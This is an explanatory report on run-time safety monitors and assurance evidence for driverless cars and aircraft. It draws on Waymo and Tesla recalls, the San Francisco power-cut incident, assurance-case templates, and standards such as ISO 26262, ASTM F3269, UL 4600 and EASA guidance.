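The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* describes three more entries into construction zones near Burlingame, California, and a car that tried to pass a police cruiser slowing traffic. In November 2026 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's robotaxis from its freeways. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports that Waymo then suspended interstate driving across the country. The DMV and Waymo had to shrink the operational design domain because the cars could not reliably detect when they were leaving it.

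*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo filed two further recalls that month, each covering all 4,488 of its vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes, a problem for which Waymo was still developing a remedy. The other concerned cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals. The fault there was in the rule for ending a stop. A monitor that correctly stops the car gives little protection if the car moves off too soon.

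A software fix can also fail to solve the problem. Waymo issued a recall in December 2025 because its cars had passed stopped school buses with flashing red lights. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the remedy had worked because most of the reported incidents came after the date Waymo gave for completing the update, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. This is a good reason to doubt the fix, but the count alone cannot prove that it had no effect, because the fleet was growing and a larger fleet meets more school buses. To measure the effect, investigators would need the number of incidents per encounter with a stopped bus.

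Poor visibility is a more familiar limit on the envelope. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2.4 million Teslas after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. The agency asked whether Tesla's driving software could detect such conditions and respond properly, which is what an environment guard is meant to do. Tesla's system relied on a human driver to take over, so a late warning would have left the driver little time to do so.

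Robotaxis have hit thin obstacles in good visibility. Waymo recalled about 1,200 vehicles in May 2025 after low-speed collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. Any checks the cars had at the time did not compensate for what the driving software missed.

A Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026. The student reported minor injuries, and the NTSB has not yet determined the cause. Waymo said the car had braked from about 27 km/h to under 10 km/h before contact, which would have removed more than 85% of its kinetic energy. Outsiders cannot tell from that account whether the learned driver started braking or the validation layer forced it to, so they can infer little about the monitor from the braking.

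### When many cars stop at once

Stopping is the usual recovery action when a driverless car cannot find a safe path. It works for one car on a quiet street, but a car stopped in a traffic lane can block an ambulance or cause a rear-end crash, and some events make many cars stop at the same time.

After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic near the Presidio in San Francisco. Some ran out of charge and needed towing, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. A car without charge cannot pull over or clear the road for a fire engine, so a car's envelope should require enough charge to reach a safe place to stop, just as an aircraft carries reserve fuel.

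Flooding produced a harder case in November. Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026) describes water up to three feet deep. Stopping before deep water is correct, but a car that stops in a traffic lane also needs a way to turn around or someone to move it.

The clearest common-cause failure came on 20 December 2025, when a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo later explained that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. They sent so many requests that staff fell behind, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

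If 800 cars each meet a dark signal every three minutes, and half of those encounters lead to a request for help, staff receive 8,000 requests an hour. Forty people who take 30 seconds over each request can answer 4,800, so the backlog grows by 3,200 an hour. On a normal day, when only a few cars need help at any moment, the same staff would have almost nothing to do. Testing one car at a time would not reveal the problem.

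Waymo responded by giving the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross junctions where the signals have failed with fewer requests for human checks. That should reduce the blockages, but it also leaves more of the decision at those junctions to the learned driver.

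## Expert reviews and standards: what counts as sufficient evidence

Manufacturers have to decide whether a monitored system is safe enough before it has a service record. Many set out their reasons in an assurance case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is safe enough for a particular use. The evidence can include proofs, simulations and test flights. Manufacturers have to explain why the evidence is enough when taken together, and assessors look for gaps in the explanation.

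### Dividing the claim

A claim such as "the car is safe" is too vague to test. Engineers therefore replace it with narrower claims until evidence can support each one directly. For the car approaching a stopped lorry, the top claim might be that the car hits a stopped vehicle in no more than one in 100,000 approaches. The template by Bloomfield and colleagues would divide it into three:

- Component: the network misses a stopped vehicle in no more than one in 1,000 approaches.
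- Guard: the guard trips at least 65 metres away in at least 99% of approaches.
- Recovery: once the guard trips, the car stops within 65 metres.

A side claim must then justify why these three claims together support the top claim. Bloomfield and colleagues find the structure unremarkable and say the difficulty lies in the side claim. All three claims could be true even if the guard missed half of the vehicles that the network missed, in which case the car would crash once in 2,000 approaches.

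The template leaves the recovery claim undeveloped because established methods can verify conventional recovery software. Those methods can confirm that the software does what its designers intended, but not that the intended action is right. The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian was carrying out a planned manoeuvre after misjudging the collision. A recovery claim therefore needs as much argument as a guard claim, especially about what the machine does after it stops.

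Engineers also record reasons for doubt, which the template calls defeaters. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe a claim is false, such as a test in which the guard missed a lorry. An undercutting defeater is a reason to distrust the support for a claim, such as every test having taken place in dry weather. Engineers answer a defeater with more evidence or a narrower claim, or leave it visible in the case. There is no settled way to calculate how much confidence remains after several partial answers, so engineers usually just judge whether a doubt still matters.

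A careful argument cannot make up for insufficient evidence. In one of the template's examples, human drivers took over from an automated car 110 times in 1.4 million miles. This record supports the claim that the car would crash at most 89 times per million miles. Conventional cars in the United States crash about twice per million miles, so the claim, though cautious, is far too weak to justify putting the car on the road.

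### Objections from the workshops

Bloomfield and colleagues looked for defeaters in two workshops with people from the UK Ministry of Defence and Dstl and outside experts from the United States and Germany. The table lists five objections to monitors and the replies given in the templates.

| Objection | Proposed reply |
|---|---|
| Overzealous guards make the wider system unsafe | Analyse and simulate the whole system, and weigh false alarms against missed dangers |
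| The component and guard share causes of failure | Use different kinds of input and separate computers, or justify a level of dependence and allow for it |
| The guard takes too long | Simplify it, and raise an alert when it is struggling |
| Engineers cannot fully verify a learned guard | Use only verifiable learning methods, or argue that the guard is reliable instead of correct |
| The monitor becomes out of date as the component or surroundings change | Assess each change, test again, and release it to a few vehicles first |

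The reply about guards that trigger too often correctly includes risks outside the car, because a needless stop mainly endangers the people behind it. But analysing those risks doesn't reduce them. If a guard cannot distinguish a parked van on a bend from a real hazard, adjusting its threshold to reduce false alarms will make it miss more real hazards. The reply is sufficient only if the designers set a limit on false alarms and the guard meets it without losing too much coverage.

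A monitor and the component it checks can fail from the same cause. Running them on separate computers protects against a computer fault but not against fog, and giving them different kinds of input helps more. The most realistic option is to allow for some dependence between their failures, but engineers rarely have enough data on rare failures to measure how much to allow.

The reply about slow guards is the strongest, because engineers can measure a simple program's longest running time. But if the guard's output is late, the system has to start the recovery action, not just raise an alert.

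Verifiable learning methods exist mainly for small networks, and the National Academies say verification is orders of magnitude behind current perception models. A small learned guard that reads speeds and distances might be verifiable, but one that interprets camera images would not be. Developers can argue that the guard is reliable instead of verifying it, but this brings back the burden of testing. To claim 99.99% coverage, they need about 30,000 staged emergencies without a miss, and engineers have to repeat the tests when they retrain the guard.

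The reply about outdated monitors is the weakest. If a developer gives a retrained network to 50 cars that each drive 300 km a day for a month, and none of them crashes in those 450,000 km, the developer can rule out, with 95% confidence, a crash rate above one in 150,000 km. A much smaller increase in crashes could still be unacceptable. For changes too frequent to manage otherwise, the template recommends a monitor that continually checks performance. This is circular if the changes have made the monitor less effective, as retraining did in the simulations by Terrosi and colleagues. The reply works better for a hazard covered by a Simplex proof, because that proof doesn't depend on how the component behaves.

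The workshop participants also asked what happens when a person is one of the guards, or has to take over when the monitor fails. Bloomfield and colleagues considered this important but did not include it in the template. A safety case for a car like Uber's would have to cover it, because the operator was that car's last safeguard.

These workshops were good for finding doubts, but they did not measure how often each problem occurs or test the replies. Wide agreement among experts is weaker evidence than measured performance. For example, many engineers expected programs written by separate teams to fail almost independently, until Knight and Leveson counted the shared failures and found far more than independence would predict.

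### Aircraft: replacing proof of the component with proof of the monitor

ASTM F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), gives a monitor the clearest role. A manufacturer may use run-time assurance instead of, or alongside, the usual design evidence for a component. ASTM lists this edition as active. It mainly covers unmanned aircraft, though it may also apply to parts of crewed ones.

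Its mandatory requirements cover how rigorously engineers develop the monitoring parts, how those parts check and exchange data, and how the system switches between the component and the recovery action. The designer must account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery, make the system detect failures in the monitoring parts, and confine the system to conditions in which both the guard and the recovery action work. If the guard works up to 90 knots but the recovery action only up to 70, the aircraft may not rely on the monitor above 70.

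The standard also recommends, but does not require, that the designer set an acceptable false alarm rate, prevent chattering, and not use a monitor to make up for a badly designed component. A manufacturer could therefore comply without setting a limit on false alarms. That is a serious gap, given how much trouble false alarms caused for earlier ground-warning systems and for the simulated cars.

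The 2021 edition also lets manufacturers upgrade the component after certification with few changes to the approval. This is reasonable where a Simplex proof covers the hazard, but elsewhere the manufacturer should measure the monitor's coverage again.

The input manager's checks on unassured data can also miss errors that look like valid data. The manager might reject any compass heading outside 0 to 360 degrees, but a reading of 90 degrees would pass even if the true heading were 270, unless the manager also compared it with the aircraft's recent motion. Similarly, a list of objects from a camera network can be correctly formatted and consistent over time but omit a person.

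### Cars: dividing a safety requirement

ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in a car's electronics and software, assigns safety requirements a level from A to D. Level D demands the most rigorous development. Below A is "QM", for which ordinary quality management is enough. The second edition, from 2018, lets engineers divide a level D requirement between two sufficiently independent parts in three ways:

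| First part | Second part |
|---|---|
| D | QM |
| C | A |
| B | B |

Each part must be able to meet the original requirement on its own. If one part is a monitor, it should receive the higher level. When the two levels are D and QM, engineers would develop the monitor to D, the strictest level, and the learned component would need only ordinary quality management for that requirement.

This greatly reduces the evidence needed for the component, but the conditions limit when this is possible. A laser guard could meet a requirement not to hit a large stationary object, whatever the network did, but it could not by itself meet a requirement that depends on telling pedestrians from vehicles. The levels also describe how carefully engineers develop a part, not its measured failure rate, so two level B parts may both fail at once more often than one level D part fails.

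ISO 26262 also covers only malfunctions, and a network that misses a cyclist because its training data contained too few cyclists is working as built. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm from such limitations. It requires engineers to find the conditions that trigger errors, such as low sun, and to show that the remaining risk is acceptable, including the risk from situations nobody has thought of. A monitor can reduce the risk, but it can also cause needless emergency braking, which is a hazard that the engineers have to assess. In this respect ISO 21448 is stricter than the aviation standard.

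ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adapts both approaches to components that use AI. Engineers derive the component's safety requirements from those of the vehicle, then support them with evidence about the component's data, training, testing and performance after release. A monitor can make these requirements less demanding, but engineers still have to show that the component meets them. "PAS" stands for "publicly available specification", which ISO can publish before there is enough agreement for a full standard.

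UL 4600 is broader and requires a safety case for the whole autonomous vehicle. The National Academies describe how evidence and reasoning must support each claim in a safety case. The standard's third edition, from 2023, added material on autonomous lorries. UL 4600 does not prescribe a monitor or forbid a learned one, so the result depends heavily on how critically the assessors read the safety case.

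### Rules that leave the design open

IEEE 2846, from 2022, sets out what models such as RSS should assume about other road users in common situations, for example that there is a limit to how hard the vehicle ahead will brake, but it does not set the values. In the earlier RSS example, assuming a limit of 8 metres per second squared required a gap of 83 metres, and assuming 10 required 94. A car using either limit could comply with IEEE 2846, so a statement of compliance does not show how cautious a car is.

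UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, instead sets requirements for the behaviour of the whole car. It first applied at up to 60 km/h, and a later amendment extended it to 130 km/h. Under one of its rules, the car must avoid hitting a slower vehicle that cuts in if the time to collision is more than

closing speed / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 seconds.

If the automated car is 10 metres per second faster than the vehicle cutting in, the limit is about 1.2 seconds, or 12 metres. The rule assumes that the other vehicle holds its speed and that its move was visible beforehand. Under RSS, the driver who cut in would be responsible for a crash from this distance, but the UN rule still requires the automated car to avoid it.

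This rule is the same whether the learned driver or a monitor applies the brakes. That makes it hard to evade through system design, but passing the test provides little evidence about the monitor. The draft of a broader UN regulation on automated driving, completed in early 2026, adds a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, and reports from vehicles in service. Those reports could finally provide data on coverage if regulators required companies to record when the monitor intervened.

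### European aviation guidance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is still developing its rules on machine learning. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, in response to the EU's AI Act. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA also published a proposed third issue of its technical guidance in June 2026.

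*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) lists the four parts of EASA's approach: an analysis of trustworthiness, AI assurance, human factors and safety risk mitigation. AI assurance covers the evidence about the component, including its data and training. A monitor belongs under risk mitigation, which in EASA's 2024 guidance deals with the risk that remains after the other work. It therefore supplements the evidence about the component more than it replaces it.

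In a paper for aviation regulators in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) states that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations". The amount of assurance should nevertheless depend on the risk and on how much people rely on the system. EASA adds that an AI tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output.

That exception applies to tools used by aviation organisations, and extending it to every monitored component would be a mistake. A guard that prevents collisions checks only that a flight path avoids the hazards in its rules, so it does not fully verify the path. EASA also warns that simply putting a person "in the loop" is not enough, which is relevant to designers whose recovery action is to call the pilot.

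### The National Academies

The National Academies use two figures to illustrate the gap between classifier accuracy and safety requirements. The best image classifier they cite labels 97% of a standard set of pictures correctly, while a common baseline for a safety-critical system is an error rate of 10⁻⁹. Taken literally, these figures mean that the safeguards around such a classifier could miss no more than one in 30 million of its errors, and no realistic test could show that they meet that limit.

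The comparison exaggerates the problem, however, because error rates for safety-critical systems usually count dangerous failures per hour, while many labelling errors, such as confusing two breeds of dog, would not affect a car's safety. The conclusion that better training alone will not close the gap is still sound.

The National Academies committee offers two different remedies. Engineers can add safeguards, such as fault detection, radar and lidar, but the committee warns that these may not fully compensate when a model degrades or fails to recognise something. It also finds that engineers must redesign learned components to maintain verified accuracy throughout the conditions in which they operate. The committee evidently wants both good safeguards and much better evidence about the component.

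The National Academies also want manufacturers to demonstrate safety before wide use, and an independent body to analyse crashes and near misses afterwards. Both proposals are sensible, because no safety case or test track can cover every situation. The findings are a committee's consensus on the field as of the end of 2024 and include no new measurement of how well monitors work.

### Where the documents disagree

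The table compares the documents relevant to both the evidence for the component and the use of learned monitors. Some answers are inferences, because few of the documents address these questions directly.

| Document | Can a monitor reduce the evidence needed for the component? | Can the monitor itself be learned? |
|---|---|---|
| Adelard template | Yes, if the side claim holds | Best avoided |
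| ASTM F3269 | Yes, where the guard and recovery both work | Only if it reaches the required assurance level |
| ISO 26262 | Yes, if the parts are independent | No specific ban, but it must meet its assigned level |
| ISO 21448 | Only by reducing the risk of the whole function | No specific ban |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Yes, by making the component's requirements less demanding | Yes, with its own evidence |
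| UL 4600 | If the safety case justifies it | If the safety case justifies it |
| EASA guidance | Partly, depending on risk and reliance | It would need AI assurance itself |
| National Academies | Not as a substitute for verified accuracy | Yes, to detect unfamiliar inputs |

The sharpest disagreement about evidence is between ASTM and the National Academies, and much of it arises because they have different hazards in mind. ASTM's main example is ground collision avoidance, where a simple guard can detect the danger from a terrain map. The National Academies are more concerned with perception in open worlds, where no simple guard can check whether a network has recognised every object. Each position is justified for the kind of hazard it addresses. A single car faces both kinds, so its developers may need little evidence about how the network sets the car's speed and a great deal about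 how it detects pedestrians.

The disagreement about learned monitors is harder to resolve. The National Academies recommend giving every learned component its own detector for unfamiliar inputs. They admit that the data for such a detector are paradoxical, because engineers who collect unfamiliar examples will usually train the component on them, which makes the examples familiar. Engineers can hold some examples back for testing, but they cannot check before deployment whether these resemble what the system will encounter later. Bloomfield and colleagues avoid this difficulty by keeping machine learning out of the guard.

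A designer can follow both recommendations by using a learned detector without relying on it in the assurance case. Suppose a simple guard prevents 90% of the crashes the network would cause, and a learned detector seems to prevent half of the rest. The car may be safer with both, but the designer should claim only 90% until there is strong evidence for the detector. Even if the case leaves out the detector's benefits, it has to include the detector's false alarms, because needless braking could cause crashes.
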